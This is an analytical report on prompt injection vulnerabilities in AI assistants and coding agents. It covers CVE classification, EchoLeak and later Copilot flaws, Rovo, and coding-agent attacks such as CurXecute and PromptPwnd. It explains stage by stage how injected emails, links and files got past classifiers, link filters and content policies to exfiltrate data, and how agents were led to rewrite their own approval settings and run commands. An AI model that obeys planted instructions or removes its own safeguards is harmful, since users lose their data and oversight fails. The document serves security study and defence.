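The CVE record gives a clearer chronology because each entry concerns a particular product. Early entries involved LangChain, a popular open-source framework for connecting language models to other software. CVE-2023-29374, from April 2023, affected a LangChain component for arithmetic. The component used a model to turn the user's question into Python code, then ran the code. A user could inject an instruction that made the model write a different program, which LangChain would also run.

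MITRE lists another LangChain flaw, CVE-2023-32786, as an example of CWE-1427. The injection made the service fetch data from any address the attacker chose. This can expose systems reachable only from inside a company's network, and the fetched text could also carry further instructions into the application's later tasks.

In both cases, the attacker used prompt injection to control what the model wrote, and ordinary software then acted on that output without checking it. OWASP's 2023 list cited a code execution flaw in LangChain under its second entry, insecure output handling, rather than under prompt injection. This was sensible because a developer can stop running a model's output as code, or run it somewhere harmless, without making the model better at telling instructions from data.

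The 2024 entry CVE-2024-5565 covers Vanna.AI, a library that turns questions into database queries and then writes Python code to chart the results. MITRE describes how an injection could replace the charting code with the attacker's own. MITRE's examples also include CVE-2024-48746, a flaw in an AI add-on for a business dashboard that let an attacker run code through its natural-language feature.

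EmailGPT's entry, CVE-2024-5184, was different because the attack did not depend on a code interpreter. A malicious user could take over the service's logic by direct injection, making it reveal its built-in prompts or carry out unwanted prompts. Strangers had done something similar to the Twitter bot in 2022.

GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 was closer to the data thefts that researchers had been demonstrating. GitLab sells software for storing code and tracking work on it, and teams use its "issues" to discuss bugs, sometimes privately. According to GCVE's official record, an attacker could use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue. The attack was difficult to carry out and required a low-privilege account and some action by a victim. GitLab gave it a CVSS score of 6.4, or medium severity.

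A researcher had reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. GitLab reserved the CVE number on 4 April 2024 but published the record on 13 February 2025, when fixed versions were available. The year in a CVE number can therefore differ from the year the record was published, which can mislead anyone counting by year. CISA assessed the record on the day it was published and marked exploitation as "none".

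### Two changes in bookkeeping

GitLab filed its flaw under CWE-1427, a category that did not exist when GitLab reserved the CVE number. Contributors had sent MITRE material on prompt injection in March and August 2023, and Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the CWE-1427 entry in June 2024. MITRE released it on 19 November 2024. The LangChain, EmailGPT and Vanna.AI flaws were already public by then, so whoever filed them had to use other categories.

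MITRE created the CWE-1427 category in late 2024, and organisations gradually began to use it. A graph of vulnerabilities labelled CWE-1427 would therefore show none before then and a rise afterwards, even if attackers and developers had behaved the same throughout.

Microsoft made the other change in June 2024, when it announced that it would issue CVEs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. Vendors had mainly used CVEs to tell customers which programs to update, so they often issued none for flaws they fixed on their own servers. Most AI assistants run on the vendor's servers, so many of their flaws had received no CVE number. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat on its servers in 2023 without issuing a CVE, whereas EchoLeak, a later flaw it also fixed on its servers, became CVE-2025-32711.

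Other companies also assign CVE numbers to such flaws. In November 2026 Amazon published a CVE for a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted programming service, that let planted content lead to commands running in a subscriber's workspace. Amazon had already fixed the flaw, and customers need to do nothing, according to the GCVE record.

Both changes make the public record more complete, but they also make its early years look quieter than they were. Better record-keeping explains only part of the rise. Companies also released many more agents over the same period, and agents with more tools give injected text more ways to do damage. The CVE record alone is not enough to separate these causes.

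### What the count of CWE-1427 includes and misses

On 4 December 2026 GCVE listed 32 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, up from 19 in mid-October. The total is small enough that a few active organisations can change it substantially.

A version of the list in GCVE with records up to November 2025 had only six entries. Salesforce had published four of them, covering two programming products, within about 15 minutes on 4 November. The other two were GitLab's entry and one that the security company Tenable assigned for Windsurf, a coding tool.

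The recent increase in prompt injection entries may also partly reflect one company numbering many more flaws of every kind. VulnCheck, which researches vulnerabilities and assigns CVE numbers, numbered four of ten prompt injection entries that GCVE shows from October to early December 2026. According to GCVE, VulnCheck's total for all flaws over the preceding 180 days was 6,106 at the October count and 10,299 at the December count.

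Two of the ten do not seem to concern language models. IBM's describes a fault in how its operating system IBM i finds a program library, and Johnson Controls' describes a flaw that lets an attacker make software load the wrong file. Whoever filed them probably chose the wrong category. Others are direct injections with modest effects, such as one that could make a monitoring software assistant reveal its hidden prompt. The rest include indirect injections, which are more serious. In LangAlpha, for instance, instructions on a web page could make an agent run code and steal stored secrets.

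CISA marked exploitation as "none" for six of the ten and "poc" (a public proof of concept) for the other four. It did not mark any as actively exploited. CISA usually makes these assessments within a few days of publication, so they would miss later attacks. But vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability records, also showed no KEV listings among its 17 CWE-1427 entries in November 2026. GCVE had already counted 19 entries in October, so the total depends on the database.

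The count omits more flaws than it wrongly includes. MITRE lists four older flaws as examples of prompt injection (CWE-1427), but none was among GCVE's six entries in the earlier list. Their official records still had their original classification.

Newer cases can also be put in other categories for good reasons, and MITRE's guidance allows this for indirect injection. The neighbouring entry, CWE-1426, which MITRE defines as failing to check the output of generative AI, would fit the LangChain flaws at least as well. If an injection ends with the attacker running commands, the assigner may choose the long-established category for that instead of the one for prompt injection. Amazon listed Kiro Web under both, but assigners don't have to do this.

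Some flaws never receive a CVE number. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2025) classes a flaw in Google's command-line coding tool as CWE-1427 and reports a proof of concept, but lists no CVE, so a search of CVE records would not find it. The figure of 32 is therefore best read as a count of how often organisations have chosen a particular label. It is certainly too low as a count of known prompt injection flaws, and it does not count attacks.

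### Whether a manipulated answer is a vulnerability

A prompt injection can be classified only after someone agrees that it reveals a vulnerability. Few people dispute this when an attacker uses an injection to steal a file, but vendors and researchers often disagree when it only changes what a chatbot writes.

In 2023, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all set limits on which AI flaws their bug bounty programmes would reward. OpenAI's rules, from April, excluded problems with the content of a model's answers unless they had a further security effect that OpenAI could verify. Google's, from October, accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and altered the victim's account or property, but excluded false or forbidden content that users generated in their own sessions. Microsoft launched its AI programme the same month and excluded injections whose output only the attacker would see.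 A company may well fix a flaw that it does not reward, but researchers can infer from the rules which reports it is likely to take seriously.

The vendors' position is reasonable because a language model can produce false or offensive text in countless ways, with or without an attacker, and a security team can't treat each one as a separate flaw with its own patch. If users talk a chatbot into insulting them, no one has gained access to another person's data.

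This reasoning is much less convincing for indirect injection, where one person plants the instruction and another reads the answer. Rehberger's phone scam in a Google document, for example, stole nothing by itself. Under a rule that requires a changed account or leaked data, the harm occurs only when the reader makes the call, and by then it looks like ordinary fraud.

Researchers also object that a harmless-looking effect can be part of a harmful attack. The false memories in ChatGPT and the planted message in Slack are examples. Both vendors at first dismissed the reports but soon had to act on them.

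I would not conclude from this that every manipulated answer deserves a CVE.

MITRE says the consequences of CWE-1427 depend entirely on context, and can range from a model producing racial slurs to an attacker running code on a remote machine. That definition is broad enough to cover almost any unwanted answer, and public records show that the organisations that assign CVE numbers have used it very differently.

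In March 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, assigned CVE-2026-4399 to Millie, a customer service chatbot. According to GCVE, a user could word questions to make Millie give prohibited information or do tasks unrelated to its job, at the expense of the company that ran it. This is direct injection, and much of it would probably fall outside the three vendors' rules. INCIBE rated the possible loss of confidential information as high, which produced a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7. VulnCheck gave the monitoring assistant that revealed its hidden prompt a score of 5.3 because it rated the possible loss of confidential information there as low.

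In October 2026, VulnCheck also gave a vulnerability in Vibe-Trading, a financial trading agent, a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7, the same as Millie's. Instructions planted in a document or web page could make the agent run commands with full control of the machine it ran on.

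## Data theft from office assistants: EchoLeak and later Copilot flaws

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is probably the best-known prompt injection vulnerability with a CVE number. It has a CVSS severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but no known victims. By mid-2024, more than 10,000 businesses had connected Copilot to their email and documents. To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker only had to send an email and wait for the user to ask Copilot a question, whereas Rehberger's 2024 attack on Copilot required the user to click a link.

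### From Aim Labs' report to Microsoft's fix

Aim Labs, the research group of the security startup Aim Security, found the flaw. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. They were looking for an equivalent of the zero-click attacks known on mobile phones. In January 2025 they had a working attack and reported it to Microsoft's Security Response Center.

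Microsoft tried a first fix in April, but in May it found more problems around the flaw. It finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until 11 June to publish, and the advisory, CVE-2025-32711, came out the same day. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that the time Microsoft took was "on the (very) high side". He said this was partly because the problem was new, and Aim had to help find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them.

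Microsoft said it had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customers. Aim Labs repeated this assurance in Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025), but said for itself only that it knew of no affected customers. Microsoft made the stronger claim and was in a better position to check, because it ran the servers. Customers would have had little to report, since the attack left nothing on the screen except perhaps what looked like a broken image.

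### Which safeguard failed at each stage

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. Outsiders cannot use the company's Copilot, but they can email its employees, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with confidential files.

The attacker first had to get Copilot to retrieve their email. Copilot would normally retrieve an email about one subject only for questions close to that subject. Aim Labs wrote a message that Copilot retrieved for questions on various topics, although Ravia does not say how often this worked.

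The first safeguard to fail was a classifier, a program that Microsoft uses to recognise injected instructions before they reach the model. It let Aim's email through as ordinary correspondence. Ravia says this was partly because injections can have almost any subject, tone or language, and there are few good collections of real ones to train a classifier on.

The model then followed the instruction by picking out sensitive information from its context and putting it into a web address in its answer.

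Copilot's next safeguard should have caught this. It is a filter that removes links to outside websites from answers before the user sees them, but it did not recognise every kind of link. Aim's first version of the attack used this gap and needed the user to click a link. The filter had the same gap for images, which browsers load automatically, so the researchers tried to make the attack work without a click.

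A third safeguard, the content security policy on Copilot's web page, stopped the researchers at first. It listed the sites from which the browser could load images, and the attacker's server was not among them. But the list included several Microsoft services, so the researchers looked for one that would forward a request to an outside server. The first they found worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar website. The second required no action from the victim, which made the attack zero-click. Google's list of approved sites for Bard had failed in much the same way in 2023.

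Copilot also normally cites its sources, which might have led a suspicious user back to the email, but Aim's message got Copilot to leave the email out of the citations.

In Ravia's account, nothing leaks until the user asks Copilot a question that brings up the email, so an employee who never used Copilot would have been safe. "Zero-click" is still accurate, because the user never has to open the email or do anything else with it. Gruss's less detailed statement to Goldman, that Copilot reads emails in the background, could suggest instead that the theft happened as soon as the message arrived.

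Ravia proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for attacks like this email, in which an instruction from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia argued that a narrower term helps engineers build more specific defences, as when programmers developed a protection against stack overflows after distinguishing them from other memory-handling errors. Willison thought the pattern was not new and didn't need a name, since EchoLeak had met the same three conditions for data theft as earlier attacks. Both could be right, because an outside email requesting internal secrets is a more specific thing to look for than an injection in general, even if the underlying weakness is the same.

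### How the score of 9.3 follows from its components

Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), a vulnerability database entry, lists the eight ratings behind EchoLeak's score. CVSS 3.1 turns seven of them into numbers, and the eighth, scope, determines which formula applies.

| Component | EchoLeak's rating | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: the attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
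| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed: the damage goes beyond the faulty component | (selects the formula) |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

The first four numbers measure how easy the attack is, and the last three how much harm it does:

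- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887
- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.6568
- Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 4.717
- Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.29, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3

EchoLeak gets the highest possible value for all four measures of how easy an attack is to carry out. If the attack had needed a click, the user-interaction value would have been 0.62 and the overall score would have been 8.2. The score would also have been 8.2 if the attack had stayed click-free but its scope had been rated as unchanged. The score is so high because a stranger could cross the boundary between outside mail and internal files without help from anyone inside.

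The attack has a low complexity rating, even though specialists took three months to develop it, because CVSS measures how hard an attack is to carry out once somebody knows how and excludes the work of discovering it. The rating does understate the difficulty of retrieval, which depended on what the victim happened to ask.

Two details in the same database entry could mislead. It lists "ASCII smuggling" among the techniques, but Ravia's account of EchoLeak doesn't mention it. The term is the name of Rehberger's 2024 attack, which hid data in invisible characters. The entry also includes advice that users make sure they have the May 2025 version of Copilot, although there was no update to install.

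### Whether EchoLeak was the "first real-world zero-click exploit"

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study that analyses a flaw Aim Labs had made public about two months earlier. Reddy and Gujral, researchers at George Washington University, worked only from published material and did not reproduce the attack. People sometimes wrongly credit them with finding the flaw.

The paper's subtitle calls EchoLeak the "First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit" against a production system, and most of that is accurate. Microsoft 365 Copilot was a production system, meaning one that real customers use. Security researchers call any working way to take advantage of a flaw an exploit, even if only its inventors ever run it. But many readers will take "real-world" to mean that somebody attacked a real company. Here it describes the product, and the only known attackers were the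 researchers at Aim Labs.

Whether EchoLeak was first depends on how narrowly the claim is defined. Reddy and Gujral also call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system, which is hard to defend because Rehberger used ChatGPT and Zapier to take an email from a real inbox in 2023. His attack can't be excluded as a researcher's test, since EchoLeak was one too.

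Ravia makes the narrower claim that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the chatbot to the malicious content or the attacker could get only certain data. This is true of the best earlier examples. The Bing Chat attack needed the user to open a particular web page, and the attack on Bard took only the start of the conversation. EchoLeak could reach anything in Copilot's prompt, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. On those terms Aim Labs has a good case, even if the basic method was not new.

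EchoLeak therefore reached the third stage of arrival, a demonstration on a live product, in January 2025, and the fourth when Microsoft acknowledged the flaw. No published evidence shows that it reached the fifth or sixth. Reddy and Gujral write that there had been "no confirmed real-world breaches" by prompt injection before EchoLeak, and EchoLeak was not a confirmed breach either.

Their paper is more useful as an explanation of the chain than as evidence about defences. Its table rating eight countermeasures against the steps of the attack records their reasoned expectations. They call the ratings theoretical in the caption and state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments, although the paragraph introducing the table explains the tick marks as full coverage "in our tests". The paper also describes Microsoft's patches as an emergency response, but the repair took about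 four months.

### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

In 2026, researchers found more ways to extract data from Microsoft's assistants. Three sets of flaws received names and wide coverage, and none has a known victim.

| Flaw | Product | What the victim had to do | From report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | About 4 months, to May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click one link | Report date unconfirmed, fixed in June 2026 |
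| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Click one link | About 8 months, to August 2026 |
| ReLeak, through the code interpreter | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | 4 to 7 weeks, to September 2026 |
| ReLeak, through generated files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | 12 to 15 weeks, to November 2026 |
| ReLeak, through images | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | 12 to 16 weeks, to November 2026 |

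SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) is a separate flaw from EchoLeak. Varonis Threat Labs, the research team of a data security company, published it on 15 June 2026. According to *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), an attacker could have taken data including login codes, emails, meeting details and private files.

The attack began when the victim clicked a link. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so the usual phishing filters were unlikely to block it. Copilot treated text in the link as the user's own request. The attack falls between direct and indirect injection, because the attacker wrote the text but Copilot received it as user input. Marking outside content as untrusted would not help, since the text does not look like outside content.

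Varonis combined this with two other weaknesses, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. One was a timing flaw in the software that cleans Copilot's answers, and the other let Microsoft's search engine, Bing, make a request on the attacker's behalf. Output filtering and the content policy had also failed in EchoLeak, though in different ways.

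At least three severity ratings for SearchLeak are in circulation. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* attributes the disagreement to user interaction, which only Microsoft counted. This explains the whole difference, because for a flaw with unchanged scope that exposes data without altering it, the CVSS formula gives 6.5 if the attack needs a click and 7.5 if it doesn't. Microsoft's score fits the attack better, since Varonis itself describes a click. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported a rating of "10/10 critical", which matches neither score.

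Some headlines also described researchers as attackers. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) covers work by Varonis, and the article's own summary attributes the discovery to security researchers.

CoSnitch, a flaw that Varonis published in August 2026, affected Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. One click on a prepared link could let an attacker take data from apps the victim had connected to the assistant. *Prompt Injection*, The Hacker News' running collection of its reports, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301 and says that Varonis found no evidence of attacks in the wild. Varonis did not say whether Microsoft 365 Copilot had the same flaw.

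The researchers repeatedly asked Copilot why a prompt could not run without user action, and its answers led them to an undocumented feature of its web addresses. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack also planted lasting false memories, as Rehberger had done with ChatGPT in 2024.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak in about half that time, so novelty, the excuse Gruss offered in 2025, cannot explain all such delays.

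### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The work came from Cato AI Labs, the new name for Aim Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. The team that found EchoLeak had again extracted data from Copilot, and it concluded that "too little progress has been made".

Like EchoLeak, all three attacks started with an email that sat unread until Copilot retrieved it to answer an ordinary request. Microsoft's protections against injection stopped none of them. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out, and each method relied on a feature Copilot offered its users.

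In the first attack, Copilot put data into the address of an image, and Bing passed it to an outside server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), notes that SearchLeak had used a similar route through Bing but required a click. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in June, and Cato reported its own findings between 29 July and 20 August, so the fix had not stopped data from leaving through Bing.

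The second attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved a document containing a link with confidential data in it, and Microsoft's servers later sent the data out while processing the file in the background. In Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document, so an employee watching the chat would have seen no sign of it.

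The third attack used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run small programs. Microsoft runs them in a sandbox, a closed environment that its documentation says has no network traffic in or out. The researchers were still able to send data from the sandbox directly to an outside server. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed that they were vulnerable.

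Microsoft fixed the code interpreter flaw on 17 September and the other two on 11 and 15 November. The interpreter flaw, CVE-2026-78501, has a CVSS score of 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4, possibly because its rating for user interaction changed. A flaw with changed scope that exposes data without altering it scores 7.4 if the victim has to act and 8.6 if not. The records for the other two, CVE-2026-124115 and CVE-2026-124132, were still unpublished when Cato released its findings.

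Cato's researchers directed AI agents to find the weak points. The agents wrote test cases, studied how Copilot refused them and adjusted the next attempt. A human team had spent about three months preparing EchoLeak. There are no figures for the time or labour behind ReLeak, so how much the agents saved is unknown, but attackers could automate the same kind of trial and error.

There is no sign that any have done so against Copilot. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) also calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". In security reporting, a campaign usually means a series of attacks by the same group on real targets, but ReLeak was a research project. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that Cato's team created the attacks to look for vulnerabilities in AI systems and develop defences for companies.

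Cato said it knew of no affected customers and no attacks in the wild. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, attributes this statement to Microsoft in the introduction but to Cato in the article itself. The difference matters, as it did with EchoLeak, because Microsoft can look for traces of attacks on its servers, while Cato can only report what it has heard. Cato also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in describing Microsoft's defences as weak. However, Microsoft repaired all three flaws, which supports Cato's findings.

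### Other cases in Microsoft's products and at Atlassian

The named flaws are only some of those researchers found in Microsoft's office assistants during 2026. In August, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a malicious document could give an attacker a continuing connection to the victim's Copilot session. Once the user asked about the document, the attacker could send Copilot prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next. EchoLeak's email, by contrast, had to contain all the attacker's instructions in advance. Lahav, who works for the security company Rubrik, calls ChatMate the first documented case of "remote prompt execution", but in 2024 Rehberger had already made ChatGPT fetch new instructions from a server.

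Another researcher, Håkon Måløy, found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file. If somebody used that file for another report, the same thing happened. Greshake and colleagues had predicted such self-spreading text in 2023. An employee had to ask Copilot to draft or edit something using the document, so the attack was not zero-click.

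Måløy published the technique on 28 July 2026, 144 days after reporting it. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft had tried twice to fix it by then, first by blocking the original wording and then by moving Copilot to a newer model. Måløy reworded the instructions, and the attack still worked on the day of publication. Microsoft could close the route by which data left in EchoLeak and ReLeak, but this attack put a false figure in a document that Copilot was supposed to write, so there was no such route to close.

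Some assistants from other companies have the same problem as Microsoft's. Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, can read Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. In August 2026, two security companies showed different ways to make Rovo send this data to an outside server. PromptArmor, which had reported the Slack flaw in 2024, hid instructions in a file. Once a user uploaded the file, Rovo collected internal data and sent it out without asking for approval, even with its web search switched off. Varonis put its instructions in a link, as it had for SearchLeak, and a logged-in user had to click it once.

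The Hacker News confirmed that only one of the two routes was closed. PromptArmor's route still worked when the company published it on 5 August, so any reader could have tried it on a Rovo customer.

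## Coding agents: when injected text can run commands

The flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Rovo mainly put documents and messages at risk. Coding agents, which programmers use to write code, install software and run tests, are more dangerous because they can use a command line to run almost any program on the computer. An attacker whose text controls the agent can do whatever the programmer could do from that command line.

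A programmer's computer usually holds source code and passwords for other services, and often has access to a company's internal systems. Some agents run instead on build servers, which test a project's code and assemble the finished software. An attacker who takes over a build server may be able to alter a program before other people install it.

A command line also makes data theft easier. Rehberger and Aim Labs had to find an image or link that would carry data out of a chat window, but an agent with a command line can run a program that sends files over the internet.

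### What coding agents read and what they may do

Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* lists source code, web pages, GitHub bug reports and tool output as places where an attacker could plant instructions. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that even a file's name can work. GitHub did not consider this a security issue and released no fix, because the editor's Workspace Trust feature can restrict untrusted projects. That is a reasonable answer for a project from an unknown author, but the feature helps less with a trusted project that accepts bug reports from anyone.

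Many agents also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools such as Slack or a database. The model learns how to use each tool from a written description, so a dishonest toolmaker can put hostile instructions in the description, or add them after the user has approved the tool. Tools from honest makers can also pass on hostile text. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) gives issue trackers, customer support inboxes and search engines as examples.

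Agents typically run with the privileges of the developer who started them. The main safeguard is that the agent asks for human approval before it runs a command or does something else risky. In 2025, however, several products let agents edit most files in a project without asking. Some of those files control which programs the editor starts and which actions need approval, so an agent that can change them can remove its own restrictions.

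Better models reduce the risk but don't remove it. In tests reported by The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model but could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users would have to keep confirming actions for now.

### GitHub Copilot and Cursor in 2025

Rehberger noticed that GitHub Copilot's agent could write to a project's files without approval in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. One of these files could hold an experimental setting that turned off all approval requests, so injected text could make Copilot change the setting and then run commands. Rehberger demonstrated this by opening the computer's calculator, a common and harmless way to prove that an attack can run commands. Another demonstration connected the computer to a server from which an attacker could control it. Instructions written in invisible characters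 also worked, though less reliably.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft said some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix on 12 August. GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, credits two other finders, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzouk. Several people had found the flaw at about the same time, as happened with the discovery of prompt injection in 2022.

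The flaw is CVE-2025-53773. Its official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12. Rehberger had demonstrated the attack in Visual Studio Code, which is a different program, so someone who read only the record could easily conclude that Visual Studio Code was never affected. Microsoft knew of no exploitation and thought it "less likely". CISA also marked exploitation as "none", but it did so only a day after publication.

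The Copilot flaw could give an attacker control of the whole machine, but its CVSS score was 7.8, well below EchoLeak's 9.3. Microsoft rated the attack as local, because the malicious code runs on the victim's computer, and as requiring user action. Both ratings lower the score without reducing the damage, so the two scores are a poor guide to which attack would harm a victim more.

After EchoLeak, Aim Labs examined Cursor, a popular AI code editor. In the attack it named CurXecute, an attacker could post a message in a public Slack channel, which Cursor would read through a connected tool. The message could make the agent change the file that lists its outside tools. Cursor immediately started the program named in any new entry, so the attacker's program had already run by the time developers could reject the change.

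Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers added a patch to their code the next day. They released the fixed version, 1.3, on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2025). The official record of CVE-2025-54135, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), was published on 5 August and lists a CVSS score of 8.6. CISA again recorded no exploitation.

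Sources disagree about which versions were safe, but 1.3.9 was the cautious choice. Abu gives 1.3 as the fixed version, while the official record counts everything before 1.3.9 as affected. AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* lists 1.2.1 and earlier as affected and 1.3.9 as the fix, which leaves the status of the versions in between unclear.

The record's account of the fault also differs somewhat from Abu's. According to the record, Cursor required approval to change an existing sensitive file but not to create a new one.

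Cursor also let users list commands that the agent could not run without permission. Researchers at the security company Backslash found at least four ways around the list, according to SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*. Such a list is hard to make complete because there are usually several ways to get the same result.

### The same attacks in every editor tested

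By the end of 2025, the problem seemed to extend beyond two companies. In December The Hacker News (2025) reported that Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in six months, 24 of which had CVE numbers. Marzouk called the collection IDEsaster, after integrated development environments (IDEs), the programs in which developers write and test code. The article lists Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline among the affected products. Marzouk was most surprised that some attacks worked on every AI IDE tested.

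In each attack, injected text took control of the model, the agent used a tool that needed no approval, and an ordinary feature of the editor then caused the harm. For instance, an editor may contact a web address given in a project file, or start a helper program named in its settings. Such features were fairly safe when only the developer changed those files. In Marzouk's view, the makers of AI editors treated them as "inherently safe because they've been there for years" and did not reconsider them when adding agents.

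Some of the attacks worked only if the agent could write files without asking the developer. It could do this by default for files inside the project, so the attacks did not require the developer to make a mistake.

Vendors recorded these flaws in different ways. One attack could leak a sensitive file from six of the products. It received CVE numbers for Cursor, Roo Code and Junie but not for GitHub Copilot or Kiro, and Anthropic addressed it in Claude Code with a security warning. The total of 24 CVEs therefore reflects vendors' policies as well as the number of flaws. It also overlaps with the earlier cases, since The Hacker News includes CVE-2025-53773 among the IDEsaster attacks.

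Another of Marzouk's findings, CVE-2025-64660, affected GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives it a CVSS score of 8 and repeats Microsoft's assessment that nobody had exploited it. Microsoft repaired it three months after repairing another flaw that let injected text run commands through Copilot.

### Agents on build servers

At about the same time, the security company Aikido found a similar problem in automated build systems. GitHub Actions, for example, runs a project's routine tasks whenever something happens in its repository, such as a new bug report. Many maintainers receive more reports than they can handle, and some have added agents to these systems to sort the reports, label proposed changes or draft replies.

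In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes projects that copied the text of a bug report or proposed change directly into an agent's prompt. The agent held access tokens, which work like passwords, and could run commands or edit the project's pages. Some projects let only trusted contributors trigger the agent, but others let anyone trigger it by filing a report, so an attacker needed only a GitHub account.

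Aikido's main example was the public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool. Researchers made a private copy of the repository, gave it test credentials and filed a bug report containing hidden instructions. The agent wrote the credentials into the text of the bug report, where anyone could have read them if the project had been public. Google fixed the problem within four days after Aikido reported it.

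Google's developers had taken a standard precaution against ordinary command injection, in which an attacker's text ends up inside a command that the computer then runs. They kept the report's text in a separate variable so that the computer wouldn't run it as part of a command. But the model still read the text and could follow instructions in it.

Exposure to the flaw depended largely on how each project had set up its agent, so CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* is too broad in describing it as affecting most major commercial AI coding apps. By default, the GitHub versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ran only for people with permission to change the project. The attack worked only if a maintainer had switched this protection off and, for Codex, also weakened a second setting. But Google got this wrong in the repository of its own coding agent, so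 other projects probably did too.

Aikido also reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies had vulnerable systems, not that anyone had attacked them. Aikido, which sells a product that looks for such flaws, withheld the details while the companies made repairs, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Its article calls the work both the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" and "one of the first verified instances". The second description is safer. The systems were real, but the attack on Gemini CLI took place in a private copy, unlike the Cline incident of 2026.

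### Kiro and other cases from 2026

On 15 July 2025, the day Amazon released its AI code editor Kiro, Rehberger reported that injected text could make it change its own configuration and run commands. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, fixed this by 5 August but issued no CVE, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*. A bulletin from AWS (2025) covers this case and two in another coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. AWS responded to those two by making the agent ask for confirmation before running certain commands.

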